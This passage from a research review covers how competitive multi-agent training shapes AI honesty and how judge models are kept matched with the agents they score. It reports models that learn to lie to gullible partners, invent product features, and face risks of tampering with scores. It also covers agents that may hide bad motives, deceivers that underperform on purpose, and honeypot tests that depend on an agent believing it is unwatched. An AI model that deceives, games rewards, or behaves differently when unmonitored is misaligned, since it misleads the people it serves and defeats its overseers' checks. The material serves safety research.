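| Qwen3-8B | Election disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Social media disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Misrepresenting a product | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
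| Llama 3.1 8B | Election disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Social media disinformation | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six comparisons, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article reported at least 78. Most of the changes were small in absolute terms. Qwen's messages that misrepresented products rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15. Audiences barely preferred the trained Qwen's pitches, choosing them over the untrained model's 50.1% to 50.5% of the time. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competition doesn't always favour lying.

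El and Zou's audiences saw only the messages, so they could not check claims against the source. Judges in this position may reward a cheat more than an honest agent. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed four language models pairs of listings for the same product, one honest and one padded with invented features. With a single invented feature, the most sceptical model chose the padded listing 80% of the time, and the others chose it more often. In terms of the earlier payoff condition, f was higher than h, so lying is the better strategy even before counting what the liar gains from each sale.

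Competition can also lead agents to tamper with scores. In an experiment in *The Missing Half* (2026), three models trained on coding at the same time and competed to be the final winner. The researchers told them that their recorded accuracies were 75%, 80% and 70%. The leader's risk score for manipulating its own or others' results was substantially lower than those of the other two models. This fits Hammond and colleagues' concern about rewarding relative performance, but the experiment varied only the models' starting positions, not whether rewards were relative or absolute.

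In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models in games where players can score more by cooperating. In *Trust-and-Split*, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the program divides the coins in proportion to their requests. The program then reveals both hands, so each player can see whether the other lied. If the player with the losing hand always leaves all the coins to the other, players average 50 points per round. If both always ask for all ten, they average 27.5.

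Ordinary reinforcement learning by self-play led every model to play greedily. The models told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because the other player asked for everything anyway. The researchers then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, which had fixed weights and ran with low reasoning effort. The smaller model learned to lie when it held the losing hand. For instance, it claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS accepted this. The reward was the same in both experiments, so whether the models were honest depended on whether their partner was gullible. A judge who had observed only the first experiment would have had no warning that a model would lie in the second.

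A method called Advantage Alignment produced better results. An "advantage" is how much better a move turned out than the average. Let a be the move's advantage to the learner, b its advantage to the partner, and S the sum of the learner's earlier advantages, with recent ones counting more. Ordinary training reinforces the move in proportion to a. Advantage Alignment reinforces it in proportion to

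a + cSb,

where c is a positive constant. When the learner has been doing well, S is positive, and training favours moves that help the partner. When it has been doing badly, training favours moves that hurt the partner. The researchers thus built reciprocity into the training rule and did not wait for it to emerge. The table shows average scores per round over eight runs. The cooperative agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

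| Pairing in Piche and colleagues' study | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative with cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The cooperative agents did best with each other and worst against greedy agents. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in earlier research, where ethical constraints could encourage cooperation but also make models easier to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost only a little to greedy partners. When the researchers trained new agents against fixed copies of the Advantage Alignment agents, the new agents learned to cooperate because cooperating earned the most.

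The pairing with cooperative agents is the most informative about character, because those agents are easy to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment took more than their share, but two of the eight runs had ended in greedy play. If those two runs scored like the greedy agents in the table, the other six averaged about 43 points to their partners' 44, so they didn't exploit them. With the same correction, the six better runs in *Split No-Comm*, a game without messages in which players divide several kinds of item, would still average about 131 points to their partners' 114. These agents seem to have learned to take advantage of partners that never retaliate, at least in one game.

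Models already have different tendencies before this training begins, and the same pressure can affect them differently. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of models played a social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude models kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 groups began at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. The models' weights did not change, so the experiment shows the effects of selecting strategies, not the effects of training.

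### Tests that could separate the two

If trustworthy and merely convincing agents behave alike in training, researchers have to test them in situations where behaving well no longer benefits them. Hammond and colleagues suggest "honeypots", tests that give an agent an opportunity to betray others and appear to be unmonitored. A betrayal would be strong evidence of bad character, but restraint is weaker evidence of good character, because the agent may have recognised the test. More capable agents are harder to test this way because they are less likely to be fooled into thinking nobody is watching.

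A known last round removes the fear of retaliation without hiding anything from the agent. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), an agent would gain 1 point by defecting in an announced last round, whatever its partner did. The benchmark ends its games at random to reduce such end-of-game effects. That makes sense for measuring strategic skill, but a test of character needs the incentive to defect. Even with that incentive, an agent may cooperate in the last round out of habit. Piche and colleagues found no difference between training on games of fixed and random length, which may mean that their agents had never learned to exploit the end of a game.

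Another test is how an agent treats strangers, because it has less to gain from being generous to a partner it will never meet again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a suitable design. In one condition, two agents with memory play each other repeatedly. In the other, the researchers tell an agent that its opponent will change between rounds and pair it with one that has no memory. All five models in the study cooperated at different rates from people in both conditions. The researchers did not train the models, but running the same comparison before and after social training would show whether any increase in cooperation was limited to partners who could return the favour.

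Yang and colleagues came close to testing what happens without reputation. They had language models act as merchants writing listings for real products, and measured what share of the features they added were false. In one condition, complaints from buyers lowered a merchant's rating and its sales. In another, its rating stayed high whatever it wrote. The penalty alone had almost no effect. It worked only when the merchant also received a note after each fall in its rating that told it to reconsider what might have damaged its reputation, but did not mention honesty.

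When the note stayed in the merchant's memory, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in two open models, and by 17 and 34 points in two closed ones. When the note disappeared as soon as the rating recovered, the merchants went back to inventing features. Merchants whose ratings never fell invented features throughout.

Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty, and they prefer it to obedience because obedience may disappear under pressure. It may be good enough for an online marketplace, but it is poor evidence of character, because the merchants were honest only when lying had cost them sales. The researchers rejected a version of the note that spelled out the honesty rule, because it made merchants honest even when lying carried no penalty. A designer who wants trustworthy agents should be more interested in that version. The merchants did not learn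 between markets, so it is still unknown whether training under a reputation penalty would make honesty last after the penalty was gone.

Any comparison before and after training also has to rule out other causes. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) assesses models' personalities before and after they play competitive three-player games, because misalignment can spread through interaction without any training. To measure the effect of training, researchers should therefore start each test with an empty conversation history. They also need a comparison model that has had a similar amount of training on something else. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that a model became less safe after self-play on coding problems, where it had no partners to deceive. Fine-tuning the original model on the correct solutions from that self-play lowered its safe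 rate even more, to 52% compared with 63.5%. A loss of honesty after training among other agents might therefore have little to do with those agents.

Good conduct towards other AI agents may not extend to people. Ngo worried that agents might learn to obey a broad class of artificial agents but not humans, who are very different. A commenter on *Multi-agent safety* suggested why. If agents obey a voice from the sky, one of them can climb a tree and shout "bring food", so training favours agents that ignore instructions that don't exactly match the format they are used to. A real person's instructions might not match it either. Ngo suggested adversarial training in many settings, some involving people directly, though he expected human oversight to be too expensive for more than a small part of training.

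Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still largely unknown whether the effects of multi-agent training persist in tasks unlike those used in training. El and Zou's study offers one piece of evidence on whether they carry over to real people, but only for how convincing a model is. Shown pairs of product descriptions, people preferred the trained Llama's version to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. The model had been trained to please simulated customers, and its rate of misrepresentation was slightly higher after training.

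## Keeping judges and judged agents evenly matched with self-play, opponent pools and curricula

A judge that believes every lie gets the same low reward each time, so training has no better judgements to reinforce. Similarly, if a liar never succeeds, training has no successful lies to reinforce. The liar may still learn to stop lying, which is what designers want, but then the judge has no lies to practise on.

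Researchers knew about this problem long before language models, from competitive coevolution, in which two populations of programs compete and the most successful members of each produce slightly altered copies for the next generation. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2024) treat "competitive co-evolution" and "self-play" as two names for training agents against other adaptive agents with conflicting goals. The older experiments show how a contest can fail, but not how often this would happen to a modern judge, because their programs are far simpler than language models and none of them judges honesty.

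### How a contest stops teaching

Disengagement occurs when one side wins so consistently that neither side gets a useful learning signal. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, produced it with a contest between two populations, each with 25 strings of 100 zeros at the start. Every string meets five random opponents, and whichever has more ones wins. Mutations produce ones and zeros equally often in one population, the hosts, but favour ones by three to one in the other, the parasites.

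In a typical run, the populations disengaged for about 250 generations. The parasites beat every host they met, so no string scored better than others in its population, and the algorithm effectively chose parents at random. Both populations got worse, drifting towards the levels that mutation alone would produce, about 75 ones for parasites and 50 for hosts. A neural network trained with reinforcement learning wouldn't drift in quite this way, because equal rewards provide no learning signal, but it wouldn't improve either.

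*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) describes a case closer to judging. Poker players who give away their hands through gestures lose money to opponents who can read them, so good players learn to give nothing away. Once nobody's gestures reveal anything, the ability to read them is worthless and can fade. A judge could lose its skill the same way once training has made all its partners honest, and the next liar would then do well. Designers could guard against this by always keeping some scripted liars among the partners.

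Contests can also fail because strategies cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, or because agents forget what they learned earlier. Both can happen together in judging. For example, if judges learn to distrust confident answers, liars start to hedge. When the judges then learn to distrust hedging, they may have forgotten why confident answers were suspicious, so the liars can go back to giving them.

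The score of a contest doesn't reveal these failures. Cartlidge compares the problem to A-levels, the school-leaving exams in England and Wales. Pass rates had risen for 21 straight years, either because students were getting better or because the exams were getting easier. A judge that catches 60% of lies month after month may be improving along with the liars, or both may be cycling through the same strategies. Testing the best agent of each generation against the best opponents of every earlier one can show which is happening. An improving judge should beat all the old liars, while a cycling one will lose to some of them at regular intervals.

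### Saving old opponents

The usual remedy for forgetting is to keep old opponents. Early experimenters tested each agent against the best opponent of the previous generation, and later ones against the best of the last ten. Rosin and Belew (1997), in *New methods for competitive coevolution*, kept a champion from every generation in a "hall of fame". Each new agent competed against a sample of current opponents and a sample of old champions. They tested this and two other techniques on Nim and three-dimensional noughts and crosses.

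Testing agents against a hall of fame of past champions takes extra computation, and the hall keeps growing. Cartlidge points out that current opponents eventually make up a tiny part of the competition, at which point agents are training against a nearly fixed test. A judge trained this way would be very good at catching the kinds of lies earlier agents told, but might miss new ones.

Designers can avoid this by fixing the proportions. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, includes agents that play 80% of their games against their current selves and 20% against saved versions. The pool holds a fixed number of saved versions, so new ones eventually replace old ones. This limits the resources needed, but the pool may lose an opponent whose tricks are still useful to train against.

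Training with a pool also requires a way to choose the next opponent. According to *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that choose evenly among past versions waste time on some that are too weak or too strong to learn from.

### Rewarding an opponent for losing sometimes

Cartlidge and Bullock's own remedy, reduced virulence, changes what the stronger side gets for winning. They took the idea from real parasites, which often do better if they don't kill their hosts too quickly. Let x be a parasite's number of wins divided by the number that the best parasite of its generation achieved. Its fitness, which determines its chance of reproducing, is

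f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²,

where λ is a setting between 0.5 and 1. Fitness is highest, at 1, when x equals λ.

Suppose the parasites are deceivers, the best of them fools judges in 80% of contests, and λ is 0.75. A deceiver that succeeds 60% of the time has x = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and gets a fitness of 1. The best deceiver has x = 1 and gets 0.89, as does one that succeeds only 40% of the time. Deceivers that succeed about 60% of the time will therefore have the most offspring. Because they fail often enough to show which judges are better at catching them, training can favour those judges.

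With λ = 1, more wins always mean more fitness, and the strings disengaged under this setting. When Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the run but lowered λ to 0.75 at generation 250, the long period of disengagement did not occur. With λ at 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged, and both evolved more ones than either would have alone. An earlier, milder remedy by Rosin gave agents that won every contest the same score as those that won all but one, so selection still favored winning nearly every contest.

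Lowering λ too far makes the parasites such easy opponents that both populations settle at a mediocre level. The best setting also changes during training, and in 2003 Cartlidge and Bullock had no successful way to adjust λ automatically. *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization* (2011) presents a method that learns to adjust it continuously. The method worked on a simple problem and on two harder ones, sorting networks and maze navigation.

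The formula can prevent disengagement but can't reverse it once it has happened. If every deceiver fools every judge, they all have x = 1 and the same fitness, so there is again no basis for choosing between them. Used with reinforcement learning, the formula could also train a capable deceiver to hide its ability, because the deceiver could earn the highest reward by losing a quarter of its contests on purpose. That may not matter for a sparring partner that developers will discard, but it would be a poor way to train an agent they plan to use.

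Another of Rosin and Belew's techniques, fitness sharing, rewards agents for doing what others can't. Each opponent is worth one point, split equally among the agents that beat it. If ten judges catch the same liar, they get 0.1 points each, while a judge that is the only one to catch another liar gets a full point. This preserves rare skills, but it can leave a population of narrow specialists. In a matching game that Cartlidge and Bullock designed, hosts with shared rewards split into two groups, each of which could beat only half of the parasites' strategies. Reduced virulence produced hosts that could beat both halves. A population of judges could similarly split into one group that trusts everybody and another that trusts nobody. If half of their partners were honest, every judge would be right half the time.

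### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind built to play the strategy game *StarCraft II*, reached the game's grandmaster level in 2019. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) explains that self-play alone had not been enough for such a complex game, in which players can't see everything their opponents do. AlphaStar's developers first trained agents to imitate human players and then put them in a league with three kinds of agent, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes:

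- Main agents play against themselves and against the saved agents in the pool. They are the ones the developers want to keep.
- Main exploiters play only against main agents and look for their weaknesses. Once an exploiter wins often enough or has trained for long enough, a copy joins the pool and the exploiter starts afresh.
- League exploiters play against everyone in the pool and look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

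An exploiter needs only one trick that beats the main agent, even if it plays badly otherwise. The main agent will keep meeting that trick until it learns to counter it. In an environment for judging, the main agent could be a judge and the exploiters could be deceivers that each learn from scratch to fool it. The disadvantage is that training three kinds of agent takes much more computation than training one.

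The league chooses opponents by how often the learner beats them, a method called prioritised fictitious self-play in *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021). One of its rules gives each opponent a weight of

p(1 − p),

where p is the learner's chance of winning. An evenly matched opponent gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while one that the learner beats 95% of the time gets 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The learner therefore meets the evenly matched opponent about five times as often. An opponent that nearly always wins gets the same low weight as one that nearly always loses. Another rule, which *FootsiesGym* uses for its saved versions, sets the weight at √(1 − p) and so favours the opponents that the learner finds hardest. The table shows how the rules would divide a learner's games among three opponents.

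| Learner's chance of winning | Share of games with weight p(1 − p) | Share of games with weight √(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 51% |
| 50% | 72% | 37% |
| 95% | 14% | 12% |

In practice, p is an estimate and may be out of date. The league in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) saves a copy of the learner every 200 updates and estimates p from the last 32 games against each opponent. It spreads 10% of the total weight evenly over all opponents, which helps to catch forgetting because the learner occasionally meets an opponent that it used to beat easily. The learner also plays against scripted programs in a separate set of games.

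Whether a judge is evenly matched with a partner depends on how far its accuracy is above chance. Suppose the judge has to say whether a partner is lying, and the partner lies half the time. A judge that guesses will be right in 50% of rounds, so weighting partners by p(1 − p), where p is the judge's accuracy, would give the highest weight to partners the judge can't read at all. A designer could instead use q(1 − q), where q = 2p − 1 measures how far the judge is above chance. That weight is highest when the judge is right 75% of the time.

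### Choosing environments by regret

The environment also affects how hard the judge's task is. The same liar is easier to catch if the judge can see its past answers or has time to check them. PAIRED, a method that Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a program to choose the learner's environment. If that program earned reward whenever the learner failed, it could build mazes with no way out, from which the learner would learn nothing.

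PAIRED avoids this with two learners, a protagonist and an antagonist, that attempt the same environment separately. The program that builds the environment earns

regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return,

where the return is the total reward an agent collects. The antagonist tries to collect as much as it can, which makes it the builder's ally.

Suppose the two learners are judges, and each scores between 0 and 1 for spotting liars. The regret is 0 if both score 0 because the scenario contains no evidence, and also if both score 0.9 because the lies are obvious. If the antagonist scores 0.8 and the protagonist 0.3, the regret is 0.5, and the antagonist has shown that the scenario has a solution the protagonist missed. As the protagonist catches up, the regret falls and the builder has to look for new scenarios.

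Cartlidge describes a forerunner from 1998, the "friendly competitor", in which parasites were rewarded for being easy for one population of hosts and difficult for another. Both methods use a second learner to separate hard problems from impossible ones, so both depend on that learner's ability. If a lie could be caught but neither judge knows how, the regret is 0, so the builder has no reason to include it. Dennis and colleagues worked mainly with agents navigating mazes, so it is an open question how well their method would train judges of honesty.

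### What happened with language models

In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) compared opponents for a language model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, that was learning to play six games, including Connect Four and Liar's Dice. In separate experiments, the model played against random moves, itself, and a search program at six levels of strength. It won 56.6% of its games against random moves and about half against itself. Against the search program, its win rate ranged from 35.2% at the weakest level to 5.4% at the strongest.

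The researchers then trained the model on the recorded games, favouring moves that had usually led to wins. Self-play produced the largest improvement. Games against very weak or very strong opponents were less varied, because the better player kept winning in the same few ways. The model also made few good moves against strong opponents. When the researchers duplicated moves from games against the weakest search program until they had as much data as from self-play, the trained model got worse. It got worse again when they also matched the balance between good and bad moves.

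The search program isn't a language model, so part of the difference may be due to the kind of opponent rather than its strength. More surprisingly, the model learned less from the opponent that made random moves than from itself, even though the win rate was 56.6%, which makes p(1 − p) 0.246, almost the maximum. An even score is evidently not enough to make an opponent good for training. A partner that makes random mistakes and one that lies skilfully could fool a judge equally often, but only the liar would give the judge practice at detecting deception.

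*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, a small poker game and a negotiation game for 400 steps. In the self-play version, one network played both sides, so the opponent kept updating during training. Other versions trained against random moves or against a fixed model, either Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against random moves collapsed. Learners trained against a fixed model improved at first, but stopped improving once they had found strategies that exploited it. The table compares the learner trained against Gemini with the self-play learner.

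| Training step in Liu and colleagues' study | Fixed opponent: win rate against Gemini | Self-play: win rate against its own version from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues read these figures as a sign that the first learner was exploiting Gemini while the second faced a steady challenge. The win rates don't prove this, because a learner that was improving would also win more often against a fixed opponent, and one that had stopped improving would still win about half its games against a recent copy of itself. Tests outside training are better evidence. Self-play on all three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, and training against fixed opponents produced smaller gains. Across six games, the self-play model also won 59.5% of matches against Gemini-2.0-Flash,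 compared with 18.7% for the base model. However, an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without any of this training.

These studies test how the choice of opponent affects skill at games. Some of the games involve bluffing, but none requires players to judge whether another player is trustworthy. Training against fixed opponents can also be unstable, as the uneven results in Werewolf and Avalon showed.

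### Copies doing different jobs

Liu and colleagues argue that self-play works even when the players' roles differ, because a model that gets better at one role immediately faces a stronger opponent when it plays the other. But this doesn't keep the roles evenly matched. Copies of a model share general abilities such as knowledge and fluency, but their skill at lying and their skill at detecting lies may grow at different rates.

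The overall win rate hides such a gap. If two copies take turns lying and judging, each wins half its games even if the liar always wins. The contest looks even, although it has disengaged completely. Designers therefore have to record wins separately for each role.

*SPIRAL* partly compensates for unequal roles by keeping a running average of the reward for each role in each game. It reinforces moves according to how far the result was above or below that average. For example, if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and liars win 80% of the time, the average is 0.6 for liars and −0.6 for judges. A judge's win then counts as 1.6 and its loss as −0.4, so each win affects training four times as much as each loss. Without these averages, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their score on general reasoning fell from 44% to 40%. With them, it rose from 40% to 47%. The averages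 can't help a judge that never wins, because every result then equals the average and the update is zero.

Liu and colleagues also found that skill at one game carried over only partly to others. They trained three specialists, one for each game, and had them play each other. Each won most of its matches at its own game and lost most at the other two. These were different games rather than different roles in one game, so this is only indirect evidence that a good liar need not be a good judge. But a large gap between roles is not inevitable, since Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates and imposters stayed nearly level in *Among Us* when they took turns training.

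If one role is harder, giving it more training may help. Cartlidge describes a version of the hall of fame, published by Olsson in 2001, that trains one side while the other stays frozen. The sides swap only when the learner can beat every current and saved opponent, so the side with the harder job gets more generations of training. Judges may never meet that standard, because some lies leave no evidence. A designer could set a lower standard, such as catching 70% of lies, but a judge that lacks the necessary ability may not meet that either.

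Evolution gives little reason to expect that judges and judged agents will become evenly matched on their own. Fossils suggest that over much of the last 60 million years, predators that chase prey over long distances evolved more slowly than their prey. Biologists attribute such gaps to unequal stakes, since a rabbit that loses the chase dies, while a fox that loses it only misses a meal. Stakes in judging can be just as unequal if a liar loses all its partners when caught, while a judge that believes a lie loses only one round.

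Copies also have the same blind spots. A model that never invents sources when it lies won't learn to check for invented sources when it judges. Its training may look balanced, but another model that invents sources could fool it easily. Saved versions of the same model probably share the blind spot, so adding them to the pool doesn't solve this. *FootsiesGym* builds its whole pool this way, from one continuously trained agent. A pool that includes different models and scripted liars would cover more kinds of deception, although models from different developers can also make the same mistakes.

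### Moving from competition to safer training

All these methods try to keep competition going, but competition may also teach agents to deceive and manipulate. In 2020, Ngo suggested using it early and then leaving it behind. He ranked four kinds of training from the easiest way to produce a generally capable agent to the hardest, which he thought was also the order from most to least dangerous:

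- competing with other agents;
- doing general tasks in large simulations over long periods;
- doing limited tasks, such as games;
- answering questions in text.

An agent would start with competition and move down the list each time it reached a certain level of ability. The proposal rests on the idea that the safer kinds of training are hard mainly at the beginning. An agent that is already intelligent explores better, so it can learn even when rewards are rare. Designers can make language tasks almost arbitrarily hard, so the agent won't run out of challenges. It can also connect words to things it has met in a simulated world. Ngo compared such an agent to Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before the age of two but still earned a degree in four years. He thought evolution had already prepared her brain to learn from very little information.

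The proposal also assumes that the agent loses its dangerous motives along the way, which Ngo was very uncertain about. His example of the chief executive in *Multi-agent safety* suggests that the agent might only hide them. As a remedy, he suggested finding and removing the part of the network responsible for pursuing goals, then letting the agent develop a new one in safer surroundings. That requires knowing which part to remove, and assumes that it can be separated from the agent's understanding of the world.

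Changing regimes also takes work, because the agent needs retraining whenever its observations and possible actions change, and developers may have to alter the network. Some readers doubted that the gain in safety would justify this work. One argued that even a question-answering system may need dangerous abilities, since writing a good advertising slogan requires a model of human psychology. Another thought the differences in safety between the regimes were tiny compared with the total risk.

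Ngo noted that developers were already using the opposite order, training models on text first and with reinforcement learning afterwards. Language models have since become very capable that way, which weakens the case for starting with competition. In this order, competitive training would also come late, leaving less time afterwards for a language model to unlearn any bad motives.

Once a judge leaves competition, it no longer meets liars that adapt to it, and it may lose the ability to catch them. Developers could keep testing it against saved liars, but those would gradually become outdated. To find out whether the judge could still catch a new liar, they would have to train one against it.

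## Training an evaluator alongside the model it scores

When a judge's scores serve as a model's reward, developers can't tell from high scores alone whether the model's answers are good or the judge can no longer detect their faults. In a contest, by contrast, they can see that a judge has fallen behind because it loses. Several groups of researchers therefore retrain the judge as the model improves. Their judges score answers, such as essays, code and solutions to maths problems, rather than the agents that produce them. This work is evidence about whether a judge's competence can keep up with a model's, but only weak evidence about judging character.

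### Why a fixed judge becomes less useful

Early in training, a model's answers to the same question vary a lot. One misses the point and another stops halfway, so even a crude judge can rank them. After more training, all the answers are complete and on topic, and the worst may differ from the best only by one bad assumption. A judge that looks only for completeness and relevance will give them all the same score.

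*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* describes a multiple-choice question about the angular momentum of Hurricane Florence at landfall. Answers must pick one of ten options and repeat its letter five times. Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained as a judge, wrote four criteria: the answer repeats its letter five times, reasons step by step, uses the right formula and stays on topic. Two answers met all four and tied, although one assumed an implausibly fast rotation.

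Rating answers one at a time also tends to produce ties. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct rate 16 of its own solutions to a programming problem. It gave 12 of them full marks, though only 4 were correct, and chose one that was too slow for large inputs. When it compared solutions in pairs, it chose a correct one. On 300 real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked a working repair 33.3% of the time by comparing pairs and 28.3% by rating each repair separately. Always taking the first repair worked 26.3% of the time.

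Those results come from existing models, so comparing answers helps even when the judge gets no further training. Comparison also has its own weakness. In one case, Gemini chose an elaborate repair that failed over a short one that worked, apparently because the longer one looked more thorough.

### What a score gap does in training

The score gap is the difference between the scores a judge gives to two answers. Suppose a model gives answer A 40% of the time and answer B 60% of the time, and the judge scores A 0.8 and B 0.5. The average score is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62. If training moves 10 percentage points of probability from B to A, the average rises to 0.65. The gain of 0.03 is the probability moved, 0.1, times the score gap, 0.3.

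This holds for any set of sampled answers. If p_i is the probability of answer i within the set and E_i is its score, the average score is the sum of p_i × E_i. Moving a small probability ε from answer j to answer i changes the average by

ε(E_i − E_j).

The score gap is therefore the gain in expected score, per unit of probability, from shifting probability from the lower-scored answer to the higher-scored one. If the gap is zero, training favours neither answer. If the judge scores the worse answer higher, training makes that answer more common.

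A small gap between scores can still give a strong training signal, though. DynamicRubric trains its models with a common algorithm called GRPO, which subtracts the average score of each set and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 therefore have the same effect as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. If all the scores are tied, the model learns nothing from that question, which resembles disengagement on a small scale. But if a trivial criterion breaks a near-tie, GRPO reinforces the difference as strongly as if it were large. The judge therefore has to separate close answers using criteria that matter.

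### How DynamicRubric trains its judge

DynamicRubric's judge consists of two models, a writer and a checker. The writer reads a question and a set of answers from the model in training, then writes yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. The checker applies each criterion to each answer. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it passes divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that passes the first and the last scores 7/10.

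Training alternates between the writer and the model that answers the questions, which is the policy:

1. The policy stays fixed and produces eight answers to each question. The writer trains on these sets of answers.
2. The writer stays fixed and the policy trains on the resulting scores. Its answers change, so the next round starts with new ones.

The checker never changes. All three can start as copies of the same model.

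The writer earns its first reward for criteria that split the answers. If a share v of the answers pass a criterion, the criterion earns

v(1 − v),

and the writer gets the weighted average over all its criteria. With four answers, a criterion that all of them pass earns 1 × 0 = 0, and one that two of them pass earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the maximum. One that a single answer passes earns 0.1875. AlphaStar's league uses the same formula to favour evenly matched opponents, and the purpose is similar. Here it steers the judge towards questions that its current answers don't all pass or all fail.

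This reward does not depend on which answers are better. If the checker reversed every verdict, v would become 1 − v and the reward would stay the same, but a score of 0.7 would become 0.3 and training would favour the worst answers. The writer could also earn the full reward with a criterion unrelated to quality, such as whether an answer has an even number of sentences.

Anchor data, which are examples whose correct assessment is known independently of the judge in training, are meant to prevent this. DynamicRubric takes them from Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses to each question. The writer sees only the policy's current answers, so it can't tailor its criteria to the ranked responses. The checker then applies the criteria to both the policy's answers and the ranked responses, and the writer gets a higher reward if the scores for the ranked responses agree with their ranking.

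Let S_i be the score of the response ranked i-th. For every pair in which i ranks above j, the writer's reward includes

log σ(S_i − S_j) / ((j − i) × 2^(i−1)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The top part is −0.47 if the better response leads by 0.5, −0.69 if the two tie, and −0.97 if the worse one leads by 0.5. The bottom part gives most weight to close pairs near the top of the ranking. Confusing first with second place costs twice as much as confusing second with third, and 32 times as much as confusing sixth with seventh.

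The anchors stay the same while the policy's answers improve, so agreement with them doesn't guarantee that the judge is right about the new answers. The paper derives a lower bound on the average score gap between better and worse current answers, but its proof assumes that doing well on the anchors limits the judge's errors on current answers. That assumption may stop holding as the answers improve. Developers can replace the anchors from time to time, as the production version of DynamicRubric allows, but somebody then has to supply new rankings.

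### Which reward did most of the work

In the ablations, the researchers removed one reward at a time and measured the judge's average accuracy on six tests of whether it prefers the right response. Accuracy was 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the anchor reward, and 52.7% without the splitting reward. The drop of only 1.2 percentage points without the anchor reward was unexpected, because anchors are in principle necessary to tell good from bad.

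One likely reason is that the writer's instructions require every criterion to be worded so that "yes" means the answer is good. Qwen is already fairly good at judging answers, so it gets the direction right most of the time without help. Designers shouldn't count on this in areas where a model's initial judgments are unreliable. A judge that mistakes warmth and confidence for honesty would write criteria that separate the answers very well but reward the wrong ones.

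Another reason may be how the tests count ties. A judge that gives two responses the same score gets no credit, so an untrained Qwen3-8B was right only 36.4% of the time on JudgeBench, where random guessing would give 50%. Training raised its accuracy to 57.4%, but a judge that ties on half of its pairs would gain 25 points just by breaking those ties at random. On AEOLLM, which asks judges to rank several responses, Qwen's accuracy at picking the best one rose from 17.8% to 51.2%, while a measure of the whole ranking's quality rose only from 0.894 to 0.898. Much of the improvement may therefore come from breaking ties for first place.

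The hurricane example also shows the limits of the criteria. After training, the writer's criteria included whether the answer gives the values it used, names its approximation and calculates the rotation from wind speed and radius. The better answer now scored 53 and the worse one 24. But the worse answer's main fault was an implausible speed of rotation, and none of the eight criteria in the paper's example covers that. The criteria reward careful working, which usually goes with a correct answer. A policy trained on such criteria for long enough might over-optimise and learn to display careful working without being right.

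The fixed checker also limits accuracy, because training improves the writer's questions but not the checker's ability to recognise the right answers. With the same trained writer, accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 50.3% with a Llama checker of 8 billion parameters to 61.0% with a Qwen checker of 235 billion.

### A more accurate judge is not always a better teacher

The paper compares its 8-billion-parameter judge with larger ones. Nemotron-70B, a reward model that gives each response a single score, was more accurate on four of the six tests and averaged 61.8%. When the researchers used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B, the judges ranked in a different order. In the table, the first two columns are win rates and the last two are the benchmarks' own scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated the answers.

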